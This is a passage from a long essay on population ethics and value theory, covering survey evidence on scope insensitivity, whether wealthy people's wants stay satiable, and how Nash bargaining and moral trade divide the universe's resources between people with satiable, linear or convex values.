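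Many later surveys did find a response to scale, though often a modest one. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, one survey gave people either a basic list of injuries or a longer list that added dolphins, deep-water corals and young sea turtles. People were willing to pay more to prevent the injuries on the longer list, but the amount was "not a whole lot larger", according to Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018). Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. On average, people were willing to pay 1,086 kroner to prevent the smallest spill and 1,869 to prevent the largest, and only the difference between those two was statistically significant.

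### Why payments are a poor measure of value

Even someone who values birds exactly as Ben values happy lives might offer the same amount to save any number of them. Suppose he would pay $100 to save ten swans. At the same rate, 100,000 swans would cost him $1 million, which he doesn't have, as a reader points out in a comment on *Scope Insensitivity*. Most of a household's money also goes to rent, food and debts, so a household that can spare $80 a year for birds may offer $80 whatever the number.

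People may also pay for the satisfaction of giving. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch described payments for public goods as "the purchase of moral satisfaction", and a donor can get that satisfaction from the gift itself, however many birds it saves. Doubts about whether a plan will work can also affect how much people will pay. Someone who believes nets can save 2,000 birds but not 200,000 has a reason to pay no more for a plan that promises to save 200,000. Lopes and Kipperberg's respondents appeared more sensitive to the size of the spill once the analysis accounted for how likely they thought the plan was to succeed.

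Or people's values may really be concave. In a study of giant pandas that Lopes and Kipperberg cite, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. This could reflect a reasonable view of how much land a panda needs or just a tight budget, and we can't tell which from the payments alone.

### Feeling, calculation and comparison

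In 2004 the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people how much they would donate to save one panda or four. People offered more for four when the pandas were shown as dots, but the number made little difference when they were shown in photographs. Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people who calculate respond to quantity, while people who go by feeling respond mainly to whether there is any panda to save.

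It is unclear how far to trust this explanation. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, strong feelings seemed to make people less sensitive to probabilities, but Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments in many countries, failed to reproduce that result.

The project did reproduce another of Hsee's findings, that people can prefer less to more when they see only one option. In one of his original experiments, people offered about $33 for a set of 24 intact dishes. Others offered about $23 for a set that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one. Those who saw only one set had no easy way to judge whether 24 or 31 dishes was a lot, but they could see whether any were broken, so the lower offers for the larger set don't show that extra dishes are bad.

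Similarly, each person in the bird survey saw only one number. But seeing both options doesn't always help. In an experiment by Daniel Bartels, people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, apparently because the proportion was higher. The preference weakened when they thought it over.

### Are ten billion happy people better than one billion?

Questions about whole populations avoid the problem of budgets, because nobody has to pay. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans. In one, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. They were told that there were several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. Some compared happy civilisations and others unhappy ones, and then everyone compared neutral ones, whose inhabitants'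 lives were neither good nor bad.

In the table, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger one.

| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy | Happy minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 | 0.47 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 | 0.35 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 | 0.23 |

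Ben would answer 7 to all three questions about happy civilisations. Someone with logarithmic values should answer equally strongly in every row, because each tenfold increase would add the same value. But the participants' preference for more happy people faded and then reversed. Their median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, about the population of a large city.

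The decline is weaker evidence for a low ceiling than it first appears, even though people saw both options when they answered. Most of the decline also appears in the neutral column, where there is no happiness to add up. People seem to dislike very large populations as such, and several mentioned overcrowding in their comments even though the instructions had ruled it out. Subtracting the neutral ratings is only a rough correction, but it leaves a small preference for more happy people in every row. That preference halves as the populations grow a millionfold.

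In another experiment, 175 people judged whether adding one very happy person would make a world better. The average rated improvement was 1.64 points among those who imagined an empty world and 0.74 points among those who imagined one that already held ten billion neutral people. So, unlike Narveson, participants thought that adding the person would make the world better, but less so in the full world. A variable-value view like Hurka's implies the same pattern. So would a concern for average happiness, since one person determines the average in an empty world but barely changes it among ten billion.

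### What happens when people think longer

Caviola and colleagues also tested whether reflection changes these judgments by telling some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. They asked 213 people to compare 1,000 people at level 100 with a larger population at a lower level, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is the best bliss imaginable. In the table, ratings below 4 favour the 1,000 blissful people.

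| Larger population | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at level 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at level 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at level 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at level 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at level 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection moved every answer towards the larger population, but it hardly changed how much ratings rose with population size. From 100,000 to a billion people at level 50, the rating rose by 0.20 points among those who followed their gut and by 0.27 among those who reflected, so both groups treated a billion people much like 100,000.

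Poor arithmetic explains some of this, but probably not all. In a separate experiment, participants strongly preferred a group of 4,000 people at happiness level 60 to a group of 6,000 at level 40, although total happiness was the same in both. Only 47% recognised that the totals were equal, but the preference was just as clear among participants who got all the calculations right.

Other answers are hard to accept as anyone's considered view. When 1,000 people were at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, participants tended to think that adding another 1,000 people at −90 made things better, because it raised the average. Yet when asked in general terms, they said creating such people was bad.

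The ratio of happiness to suffering that people require also depends heavily on the question. On average, they wanted about 75% of a population to be happy if the happy felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy as if they were being tortured. They wanted about 62% if both feelings were mild and equally intense. In the formula used for Hana, those answers correspond to weights on suffering of about 3 and 1.6. But when Caviola and colleagues asked at what ratio people would push a button to create a new world, the average answer was roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering. With a weight of 100, settling the stars would be bad if even 1% of resources produced suffering. The center suggests that people may feel the same way about populating other planets, but says studies should ask them directly.

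In The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, one evaluator, Stijn Bruers, is only weakly confident that people value creating happy people as much as they disvalue creating unhappy ones, because he expects their judgments to depend on which other populations are available to choose from.

### Extinction and the loss of the future

Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills almost everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would end humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this prediction with catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of humanity. The table shows the share of people who thought going from 80% to 100% was worse than going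 from no deaths to 80%, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| What people read | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| A description of that future as very long and far better than today | 77% | 67% | 77% |

A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit, which means many people had overlooked the future's value rather than rejected it. People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to agree with him.

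However, these results are weak evidence about how many stars people want. Eva would agree with Parfit as readily as Ben would, because extinction would deprive her of a common-sense utopia. The descriptions specified that the future would be long and good, but not how many people would live in it.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of scale. It asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20% among those who got this question first, and 9.5% among those who had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million.

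Comparing the two disasters made people more sensitive to scale, but not by much. Humanity has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Suppose someone would make saving the city the top priority if its destruction were otherwise certain. If they cared only about expected deaths, they should do the same for humanity at a risk of about 0.0125%, before counting future generations.

The comparison also made no significant difference when people chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on things like healthcare and education. Coleman and colleagues gave part of a separate sample of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by stakes. Most of those who took it could apply the method to practice problems, but the training made no significant difference to their spending choices either. Perhaps they didn't see how the method applied to extinction,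 or perhaps their priorities depended on something other than expected deaths, such as a stronger duty to people in need now.

### Limited attention or a real view?

If scope insensitivity comes from limited attention, it should fade when people compare options, calculate or think longer, and it often does. People who see both sets of dishes stop preferring the smaller one, and people who are reminded of the future give it more weight. Forethought suggests that we make the same kind of mistake when we imagine how good the future could be, because imagining a galaxy of flourishing people feels much like imagining a solar system of them.

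But people may also believe, on reflection, that each addition of the same good matters less than the last. They still prefer a smaller, happier population when they get the arithmetic right, and after thinking hard they still don't judge that a billion moderately happy people outweigh a thousand blissful ones. Philosophers who understand how large 10²² is have also defended a ceiling on value, for example to avoid fanaticism.

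The evidence fits a mixture of the two. Attention explains much of the weak response at small scales, where almost everyone agrees that 200,000 birds matter more than 2,000. Its role is less clear at the scale of billions, because participants in these studies were only told to think hard, which involves far less reflection than a week of argument. Many participants also misunderstood the questions. Of the 622 people recruited for the main reflection experiment, 159 got the meaning of level 0 wrong, and 96 of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. We therefore don't know what most people would think about very large futures if they understood the question and had time to consider it.

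### A study that could tell the difference

A better study would ask about gambles between futures of different sizes. Forethought's choice between common-sense utopia and a 99.9% risk of extinction is such a gamble, but it also involves the deaths of people alive today. To exclude those deaths, researchers could tell participants that everyone now alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens. The safe option would be a future with 1,000 star systems, each with its own common-sense utopia. The gamble would give a million such systems with probability p and one otherwise. Participants would state the lowest p they would accept, then answer again with every number of systems multiplied by 1,000.

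| How value grows with the number of systems | Lowest acceptable p | Lowest acceptable p with every number 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion, as for Ben | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| With the square root | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| With the logarithm | 50% | 50% |
| With a ceiling, as for Eva | 63% | almost 100% |

On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold step adds the same value. In both questions, the gamble spans six steps and the safe option lies three steps up, so the answer is 50%.

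Someone who ignored the numbers and answered "about half" to both questions would give the same answers as someone with logarithmic values. Participants should therefore see their answers side by side, learn what those answers imply about other gambles, and have several days to revise them. Answers that came from inattention should then fall towards 0.1%, while participants who really believe in a low ceiling on value should keep asking for better odds as the futures grow.

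Caution about risk would still make the results hard to interpret, since if Ben were cautious, he could answer like someone with square-root values. Researchers would also need to ask a question that doesn't involve a gamble, such as whether a second thousand star systems would add as much value as the first.

Participants should also hear arguments from both sides, because teaching them only multiplication would teach them to answer like Ben. The case of the asteroid defence system might persuade some of them that distant happy lives can't reduce the value of new ones, and the devil's deals might persuade others that value must have a limit.

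## Whether satiable wants stay satiable under great wealth

The people in these studies live on ordinary incomes. Someone who seems easy to satisfy on such an income might still find a use for a galaxy's resources, because weak desires can start to matter once a person has satisfied their stronger ones.

### The quasilinear argument

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought considers an argument that great wealth would lead almost everyone to promote the good. It assumes that people have quasilinear preferences, like those of Gita, who valued both knowledge and happy lives:

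U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on oneself, y is spending on moral goods, f is concave and g is linear. As people get richer, another dollar for themselves eventually adds less than another dollar for moral goods. From then on, every further dollar goes to moral goods, even if the person cares about them only a little.

Forethought gives an example in its essay on moral public goods. Leaving out a term for goods that everybody values, it is

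U = √x + 0.025y.

Suppose Karim has these preferences. The last dollar he spends on himself adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x = 400. If he has $300, he spends it all on himself, so his spending looks just like Ana's. If he has $10,000, he spends $400 on himself and $9,600 on y.

The table shows the share of a fortune that goes to y, for Karim and for someone who cares a thousandth as much about y.

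| Fortune | Constant return of 0.025 | Constant return of 0.000025 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60% | 0 |
| $1 million | 99.96% | 0 |
| $1 billion | almost 100% | 60% |
| $1 trillion | almost 100% | 99.96% |

Caring a thousandth as much raises the stopping point a millionfold, from $400 to $400 million. The square root exaggerates this effect, because in most estimates wellbeing levels off faster as income rises. With the elasticity of 1.26 that Layard and colleagues found, the stopping point would rise only about 240-fold. A galaxy's worth of wealth is far above the stopping point on either curve.

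### What people might want without limit

Someone with a vast fortune might spend most of it on a non-moral want. Forethought points out that self-interested wants can coherently be linear. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want ever more shrines to their own image or temples to their god.

Some of these wants have a natural end. Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar, and who can stop buying once he has them all. But someone who wants to own as many galaxies as possible can't stop until there are none left. The earlier figures for stored energy suggest that a very long life might not take many stars, so copies and collections are more likely than long life to use up a universe.

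When someone has two linear wants, he spends all his money on the stronger one. If a dollar spent on copies of himself is worth 0.025 to Karim and a dollar spent on other people's happiness is worth 0.024, he spends only on copies, however rich he gets. (An agreement to fund other people's happiness jointly could change this.) Small differences in what people care about could therefore greatly change how they use the stars.

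### The wish to be richest

Wanting to be richer than other people is a special case, because whoever becomes the richest person alive has satisfied it completely, and more wealth adds nothing. Suppose 10% of the population owns more than 10 units of wealth, 1% more than 100, and 0.1% more than 1,000. Karim's first 10 units put him ahead of 90% of people, the next 90 put him ahead of another 9%, and the next 900 put him ahead of only another 0.9%.

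If Karim and Lena each want to be richer than the other, at least one of them is always dissatisfied. Whoever is behind wants enough to overtake the other, who then wants more. Forethought concludes that such preferences are collectively unbounded, even though each person's preference levels off. But extra resources don't make the group better off, since doubling everyone's wealth leaves every rank unchanged. Karim and Lena could stop accumulating wealth at any point without loss if each trusted the other to stop too.

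### What rich people do with their money

If the quasilinear argument is right and y is charity, richer people should give away a larger share of what they have. Forethought finds very little correlation between wealth and the share people give, and says it may be negative within rich countries. It estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, this wealth would earn $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Their wealth has since passed $20 trillion, according to WRTV's *Forbes 2026 World’s Billionaires List is here. Some rankings may surprise you*, so the same gifts would now be 5% of their income.

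The 400 richest Americans have given away a smaller share of their wealth as their fortunes have grown. In 2023 they owned $4.5 trillion and had given away more than $250 billion over their lifetimes, less than 6% of their wealth, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Vague Pledges Notwithstanding, Top Billionaires Remain a Stingy Lot* (2023). Two years later they owned $6.6 trillion and had given $319 billion, or 4.6%, according to Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*. The members of the list change, but the rise in giving was only about 3% of the rise in wealth, whereas for Karim it would have been 100%. In 2026 their wealth grew by another 21% and the share fell to 4%, according to Forbes coverage linked in Mark's *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* (2026).

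These figures leave out gifts that people have yet to make. Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Only nine of 256 have done so, according to Fortune (2025), but many of the others are still alive. Much of the recent growth also comes from rising share prices, and founders may not want to sell their shares for fear of losing control of their companies.

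Individuals also differ widely from the average. Of the 400 richest Americans in 2025, 40% had given away less than 1% of their wealth. George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026). Giving also seems to depend on how people got their money. *The Charity of the Extremely Wealthy* (Coupe and Monteiro, 2016) found that self-made billionaires were more likely than heirs to sign the Giving Pledge and to appear on lists of large donors. If people in the future receive most of their wealth without working for it, they may give more like heirs than like self-made billionaires.

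Low giving doesn't refute the quasilinear argument, because y might be something other than charity. A person worth $100 billion can't spend much of it on food and houses, so most of it stays invested. The owner may be saving for later gifts, or may value the company, power or rank. Low giving is mainly evidence against the idea that rich people's strongest remaining want is to do good.

Lottery winners would make a better test, because luck decides who becomes rich, but the two lottery studies mentioned earlier measured happiness, not giving. Experimenters can also create small windfalls with a dictator game, in which one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give another player, who can't refuse. Vallstrom cites several experiments in which the share given fell as the sum grew. This doesn't fit Karim's preferences either, though gifts to one stranger have diminishing returns,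 unlike gifts to a cause that can always use more.

### Why people might give a fixed share

People could instead be dividing their money in fixed proportions. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 2% of GDP, close to the share in the 1970s, when the average American was less than half as rich. The typical Canadian is wealthier than the typical American, but Fortune's figures imply that Canadians give less than half as large a share of their income, so custom may affect the share people give more than wealth does.

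Forethought adds that people rarely give a much larger share of their money after learning that some charities do far more good than they had thought. But Karim, with $1,000, would cut his spending on himself from $400 to $4 if charity became ten times as effective.

Forethought models a person as two agents who bargain with each other to show how fixed shares could arise. One agent cares only about the person's own consumption and the other only about moral goods. In Nash bargaining, they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where each gain is measured from what that agent gets if bargaining fails (the disagreement point). In this model, the person spends nothing on either if bargaining fails.

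Suppose Milo has the same two wants as Karim but settles them this way. His selfish agent values x dollars at √x, and his moral agent values y dollars at 0.025y. They maximise

√x × 0.025y,

which always gives a third of the money to x and two thirds to y. If charity becomes ten times as effective, the product is ten times as large for every division, so the best division stays the same. With $1 million, Milo spends about $333,000 on himself, while Karim spends $400.

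Equal bargaining power would make people far more generous than they are. For Milo to give 5% of his money, his moral agent would need less than 3% of the bargaining power. The other 95% of any fortune would then go to his selfish wants. If he owned all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, that would be 19 billion of them. So if shares are fixed, we can't expect self-interested people to have little use for the stars.

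However, the shares stay fixed only if the selfish agent's returns keep rising in the same way at every scale. If that agent values x at log(1 + x), while the moral agent's returns are still constant and the two have equal bargaining power, Milo spends 16% of 1,000 units on himself, 8% of a million and 2% of 10²². If the selfish agent's value instead has a ceiling, as with 1 − exp(−x), Milo spends only about 51 units out of 10²² on himself, and the bargaining model makes almost the same prediction as the quasilinear one. We can't tell which case we are in from people's behaviour at ordinary incomes, for the same reason that income surveys can't clearly separate logarithmic wants from bounded ones.

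### How people with linear values could end up with more

Even if most people's wants stay modest, most resources could go to people whose wants don't, partly because of differences in saving. Forethought suggests that people who don't discount the future will save more and perhaps have more children. Suppose these patient people start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%. They would own half of everything after about 230 years and 99% after about 470. But if people permanently divided up the galaxies after only 100 years, the patient would get just 7%. Patient people also aren't necessarily altruistic, since a person can save for a million years of private bliss.

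Trade could work much faster. Forethought expects people with linear values to give up safe resources near Earth for larger claims further away, where aliens may already have settled. Suppose Ana, whose wants are satiable, owns claims to a thousand distant galaxies, each with an even chance of being empty. She might sell them all to Ben, who has linear values, for a few secure star systems nearby. Ben would gain 500 galaxies on average, and Ana would be at least as content as before.

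Taking risks can also ruin people with linear values. Suppose Ben is offered 20 bets in a row, each with a 60% chance of doubling his stake and a 40% chance of losing it. He should stake everything each time, because that gives the highest expected total, but he then has only about one chance in 27,000 of having anything left at the end. Someone with logarithmic values would stake a fifth of their wealth each time and typically end up with 50% more than they started with. If thousands of people like Ben make separate bets, the few winners can be rich enough to make up for all the losers, but if they all bet on the same thing, such as whether there are aliens, they are likely to lose everything together.

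People's values may also change. Forethought thinks that if superintelligent AI helped people reflect, many more might adopt linear views that don't discount the future, for example because they found the case for separability convincing.

### Why wants might stay modest

The same essay gives reasons to doubt that people would act on such reflection. Suppose you are choosing a birthday present for your partner but suspect that after countless years of thought you would no longer see why your partner's interests should come before a stranger's. You would probably still buy the present. Forethought suspects that most people would either expect reflection to leave their views unchanged or see their more reflective self as "an undesirably alien creature".

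Institutions could also limit demand. A cap on private wealth, like the one Robeyns defends, would stop patient savers from owning everything, and a majority could ban uses of resources that only a few people want. But a government that collects the surplus would still have to decide how to use it, and voters with linear values could ask it to settle more stars.

Vallstrom, who doubts that advanced civilisations would colonise whole galaxies, also argues that evolution favours restraint. If one forager finds more food than she can use and another finds nothing, the first loses little by sharing and saves the other's life, and the favour may save her own life later. Diminishing returns therefore mean that people give up little by cooperating, and Vallstrom predicts that cooperation will increase as societies get richer.

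The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Vallstrom cites a study in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, but also the dictator games in which people with more to divide gave away a smaller share. Sharing a surplus also differs from leaving it unused, because a cooperative society might settle new stars to have more to share. Vallstrom also cites research on how species reproduce, which links plentiful resources and low population density to faster reproduction. An empty galaxy has both, so the first settlers might multiply quickly even if their ancestors on a crowded planet had stopped growing in number.

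## Which combinations of values permit compromise

If Ana's wants stay modest however rich she becomes, she and Ben can share a galaxy and each get nearly everything they hope for, whereas two people like Ben usually can't. The shapes of their returns curves explain much of this difference, but compromise also depends on whether people want the same things, what each would have without a deal, and whether they can trust each other to keep it.

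Moral trades can also be about duties. Ord's *Moral Trade* includes exchanges after which both sides feel they have better met their moral obligations. The EA Forum's *Moral trade* gives the example of Paul, who cares most about poverty, and Greg, who cares most about animals. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Greg gives 1% of his income to an anti-poverty charity. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) distinguishes moral tastes from consumption tastes. Paul may still like meat, but he gives it up because the donation matters more to him.

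### Nash bargaining

Milo's two agents divided his money by a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximises the product of both sides' gains over the disagreement point. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no way to make one person better off without harming the other. It treats people in identical positions alike. Removing options that they would not have chosen doesn't change the result, and neither does stretching or shifting one person's scale of value. The last condition is useful here because Ana's and Ben's numbers are on separate scales, so it isn't clear what their sum would mean.

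The table applies Nash's rule to two people who get nothing unless they agree. It assumes that they can use lotteries and that neither cares what the other does with their share.

| Pairing | Returns curves | Agreement | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable with linear | 1 − exp(−1000x) and x | 0.7% and 99.3% | 0.999 and 0.993 |
| Satiable with satiable | both 1 − exp(−1000x) | equal halves | almost 1 each |
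| Linear with linear | both x | equal halves | 0.5 each |
| High threshold with satiable | threshold at 80%, and 1 − exp(−1000x) | 80% and 20% | 1 and almost 1 |
| High threshold with linear | threshold at 80%, and x | a 62.5% chance of 80% for the first, and whatever is left for the second | 0.625 and 0.5 |
| Convex with satiable | x² and 1 − exp(−1000x) | 99.4% and 0.6% | 0.988 and 0.998 |
| Convex with convex | both x² | a coin toss for everything | 0.5 each |
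| Expansionist with suffering-focused | x, and a loss for any suffering | settlement with safeguards | depends on what the safeguards cost |

In the first seven rows, both people get nearly everything they want only if at least one of them is satiable.

### A satiable person and a linear one

If Ana gets a share t of the resources and Ben gets the rest, Nash's rule maximises

(1 − exp(−1000t)) × (1 − t).

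The maximum is where exp(1000t) = 1001 − 1000t, so t is about 0.0069. Ana gets 0.7% of the resources and 99.9% of what she wants. Ben gets the other 99.3% of the resources and 99.3% of what he wants.

The rule gives less to people who are easier to satisfy, so Ana has a reason to hide how modest her wants are. If she convinced Ben that her curve was as straight as his, she would get half. She would gain only a thousandth of her attainable value from the lie, while Ben would lose almost half of his.

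*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) proposes a similar division between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. For a total utilitarian, giving such minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything. The 90% figure assumes people who are even easier to satisfy than Ana in this example, since 0.01% would give her less than a tenth of what she wants. But the assumption is modest, because 0.01% of the affectable universe is still two million galaxies.

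Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be harder to maintain than to design. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, outnumber humans and vote to take the humans' share. One solution would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. But it may be wrong to design minds to consent, just as many people would think it wrong to engineer children to agree with their parents.

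Bostrom and colleagues call the general form of this idea "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. If a satiable value has some support and no direct opponents, a very rich society should give it the small share that satisfies it. For example, giving everyone alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 would take 5% of world output if the economy had doubled a little over six times, to about 75 times its 2017 size.

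### Why the starting point matters

The result changes if Ana and Ben already own half of the resources each. Ana then has practically everything she wants, so she would gain nothing and lose almost nothing by giving up her surplus. If she keeps 2% of the total and gives Ben the other 48%, she loses about two billionths of her attainable value, and his value rises from 0.5 to 0.98. Ben could therefore persuade her by offering almost anything she wants, such as a promise to keep his ships away from a nebula she likes. Without such an offer, she has no reason to give him her surplus galaxies, and they could go unused.

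Ben is in a weaker position if his partner also has a faint linear want. Suppose the value of a share t to Karim, who had quasilinear preferences, is

0.99 × (1 − exp(−1000t)) + 0.01t.

If both start with nothing, Karim still gets only about 0.7% under Nash's rule. But if he already owns half, giving up any galaxy makes him slightly worse off, and Ben can't compensate him with resources without undoing the trade. So they both keep what they have, and Ben ends up with 50% instead of 99.3%. Forethought similarly argues that if people with quasilinear preferences bargained now, they might settle for the goods that satisfy them quickly, but once they are very rich, only their linear wants are left to bargain over.

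### Trade across space and time

People can also gain from trade because they value different resources. Suppose Ana values all the resources near Earth at 100 and all those in distant galaxies at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. If each owns half of both, each gets 50.5 out of a possible 101. If Ana takes the nearby resources and Ben the distant ones, each gets 100. Both gain from this trade even if neither has diminishing returns to either kind of resource.

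Forethought imagines a larger version, in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians settle every other galaxy they can reach. The total utilitarians would lose only one galaxy in 20 billion. Groups might also want different resources. In Tomasik's example, one faction needs planets rich in iron and carbon, and another needs stars for energy.

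Differences in patience work similarly. Suppose a star will produce the same output every year for 10,000 years. Ana discounts the future at 1% a year and Ben doesn't discount it at all. If they split each year's output, each gets half of the possible value. If Ana takes everything for the first 460 years and Ben takes everything after that, she gets 99% and he gets 95%. But Ana's descendants may be just as impatient as she was, and they will get none of the output from year 461 on.

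### Trade across possible worlds

People can also trade resources in one possible world for resources in another. Suppose Ana and Ben have $1 million each and think it equally likely that people will be able to use one galaxy or a thousand. A dollar is worth a thousand times as much to Ben if there are a thousand galaxies, because he can then help fill them all. He offers to give Ana all his money if there is only one, in return for $100,000 from her if there are a thousand.

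The offer raises the value Ben can expect by about 10%, even though it looks too generous. If Ana values wealth logarithmically, she should accept a bet with an even chance of doubling her wealth and an even chance of losing a tenth of it. But Ben would have nothing in a small universe, and if many people like him made this deal, their values would have little influence there.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines such deals in the context of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one example, two great powers each have an even chance of dominating the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would control one. If value is logarithmic in resources, this gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. A side whose chance of winning exceeds about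 92% would refuse an even split, though it might still accept a larger share.

People could even bet on moral questions. Someone who would care much more about doing good if there were objective moral facts could arrange to be richer in that case and poorer otherwise. Forethought suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could decide who had won. All these deals depend on uncertainty, so people have to make them before they know the answer. The drawback is that they may commit themselves before thinking carefully about what they want.

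### Two satiable people

With the curve in the table, a 0.46% share gives a person 99% of the value, so more than 200 people could all get that much at once. If they fought for everything instead, each would have less than a 0.5% chance of winning. Satiable people therefore have the most to gain from avoiding a fight. Tomasik compares their position to buying insurance. For someone who only wants one immortal copy of herself, the value of a compromise is roughly the probability that it goes through.

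The exceptions are satiable people who want the same particular thing. Two groups with rival claims to a sacred site can't both have it, and two people can't both be the richest.

### High thresholds and convex values

Suppose Oscar sees no value in having less than 80% of the universe. If he shares it with Ana, he can take 80% and leave her far more than she needs. If he shares it with Ben, guaranteeing Oscar 80% would leave Ben only 20%. Under Nash's rule, they instead hold a lottery in which Oscar has a 62.5% chance of getting 80% and otherwise gets nothing. Ben gets 20% if Oscar wins and everything if Oscar loses, so his expected share is 50%. Tossing a coin for everything would give Ben the same expected share but Oscar only a 50% chance of winning. Oscar can win more often in the lottery because he leaves Ben 20% when he wins.

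If Oscar's threshold is 100%, giving Ana even one planet ruins his project. Someone who wants a single law to apply everywhere might have this threshold. Ana could still offer to obey the law on her planet, and she might lose less by doing so than by leaving.

Convex and concave values permit compromise because one person welcomes risk and the other avoids it. Suppose Ivan values a share x of the resources at x² and Petra values it at √x. A coin toss for everything is worth 0.5 to each. If Petra instead takes a guaranteed 27% and Ivan takes the rest, her share is worth about 0.52 to her and his is worth about 0.53 to him. Ivan could also insure Petra if two regions of space might turn out to be rich or barren, by guaranteeing her a fixed amount and taking all the risk himself. Two people like Ivan can't trade risk this way, so they do best with a lottery.

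### Two linear people and hybrid goods

Suppose Ben wants as many happy lives as possible, Nina wants as many wise ones, and neither values the kind of life the other wants. If they divide the stars between them, every star one gains is a star the other loses, and each values the outcome in proportion to their share. Tomasik notes that a guaranteed two-thirds of the stars is then exactly as good as a two-thirds chance of getting them all, so compromise has no advantage over a contest except that it avoids the damage of a fight.

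They can do better with a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both happy and wise. Suppose hybrid lives are 90% as good for Ben as the happiest lives he could create with the same resources, and 90% as good for Nina as the wisest. If they use every star for hybrid lives, each gets 0.9 instead of 0.5. But if hybrid lives are only 40% as good, Ben and Nina should keep their stars separate.

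Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* points out that even a perfect hybrid would only double what each of two partners gets. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

The factor of two applies to people with equal shares. If Nina owned only 10% of the stars, a hybrid could help her much more. Suppose each of them values a hybrid life at 80% of their ideal, and they devote 30% of all stars to hybrid lives and the rest to Ben's ideal. Ben then gets 0.94 instead of 0.9, and Nina gets 0.24 instead of 0.1.

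Forethought doubts that linear views will often be this compatible, because the best ways to produce happiness and wisdom may each use matter in a very specific way. It also warns that people with similar values can make worse trading partners than people with different ones. If two people each want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, no hybrid would satisfy both, and either might do better trading with an environmentalist.

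### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear values can gain far more if they also share a goal. That goal can be a moral public good, which is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons and that benefits all of them no matter who pays for it. In 1962, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he would benefit from its relief even if someone else paid, so people might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did too.

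Forethought illustrates this with ten billion people who have $10,000 each, or $100 trillion in total. Each person has Karim's original preferences, √x + 0.025y, where x is now spending on ordinary needs and y is spending on simulated copies of oneself. Each also gains 5 × 10⁻¹² from every dollar that anyone spends on a good they all value, such as happy civilisations. A dollar spent on copies is therefore worth five billion times as much to the person spending it as a dollar spent on the shared good.

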